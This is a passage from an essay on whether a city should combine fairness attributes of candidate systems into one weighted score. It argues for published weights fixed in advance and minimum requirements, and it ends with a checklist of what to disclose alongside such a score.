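The ranges are the most informative addition to the single score. B's score hardly depends on the weights because its results are similar on all three attributes, while C could be the best choice or the worst. A council that can't agree on weights has a good reason to prefer B. But the ranges overlap, so they don't settle the choice, and they leave out sampling error unless the builder adds it.

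### The case for one number

International IDEA can stop at five values because it doesn't have to choose a country. The city has to buy one system, and without a published formula, the official who chooses will weigh the attributes in private. For example, if the official gives consistency and correction equal weight, choosing C makes sense only if access has more than 52.7% of the total weight. Residents would never see that figure, though they might well object to it.

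A formula also lets the city commit to its weights in advance. If the council publishes them before suppliers submit their bids, no official can give consistency more weight after learning that a favourite supplier does well on it. But if someone picks the weights after seeing the results, a formula disguises favouritism better than a list of separate scores would.

One objection to scoring is that people make sound choices without formulas. A councillor might choose B because it has no very bad result, without having any exchange rates in mind. That is a good reason, but the council can write it down as minimums and apply them to every bid. The objection is stronger when a case has features nobody foresaw. The council should then be able to depart from the score, provided it publishes its reasons.

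The city should therefore set minimums, compute a single score for the systems that meet them, and print the separate results beside it. Only B meets the minimums in the table, so the council doesn't need the score to choose. If several systems passed, the score would give the council a consistent way to choose between them.

### What to publish with the score

Zhang and Chu want auditors to declare the groups, weights, tests and computer settings before scoring anything, and then to report how far each verdict varies across the settings. With Tomar's baselines and the other checks, this gives a short list. Anyone who publishes a fairness score should also publish:

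- the conception of fairness, who adopted it and when, and how people can challenge it;
- the indicator for each attribute, what it leaves out, and every group's rate behind each gap or ratio;
- the scales, weights and formula, with the reasons for them, the exchange rates they imply, and the date on which the builder fixed them;
- every group and metric the auditor tested, including any that the score omits;
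- the source and dates of the data, the version and settings of the software, and how much the result changes on a rerun;
- the number of people in each group and the range that sampling error allows;
- the other defensible choices that would put a different system first;
- the minimum requirements, what happens to a system that fails one, and the date on which the score expires.
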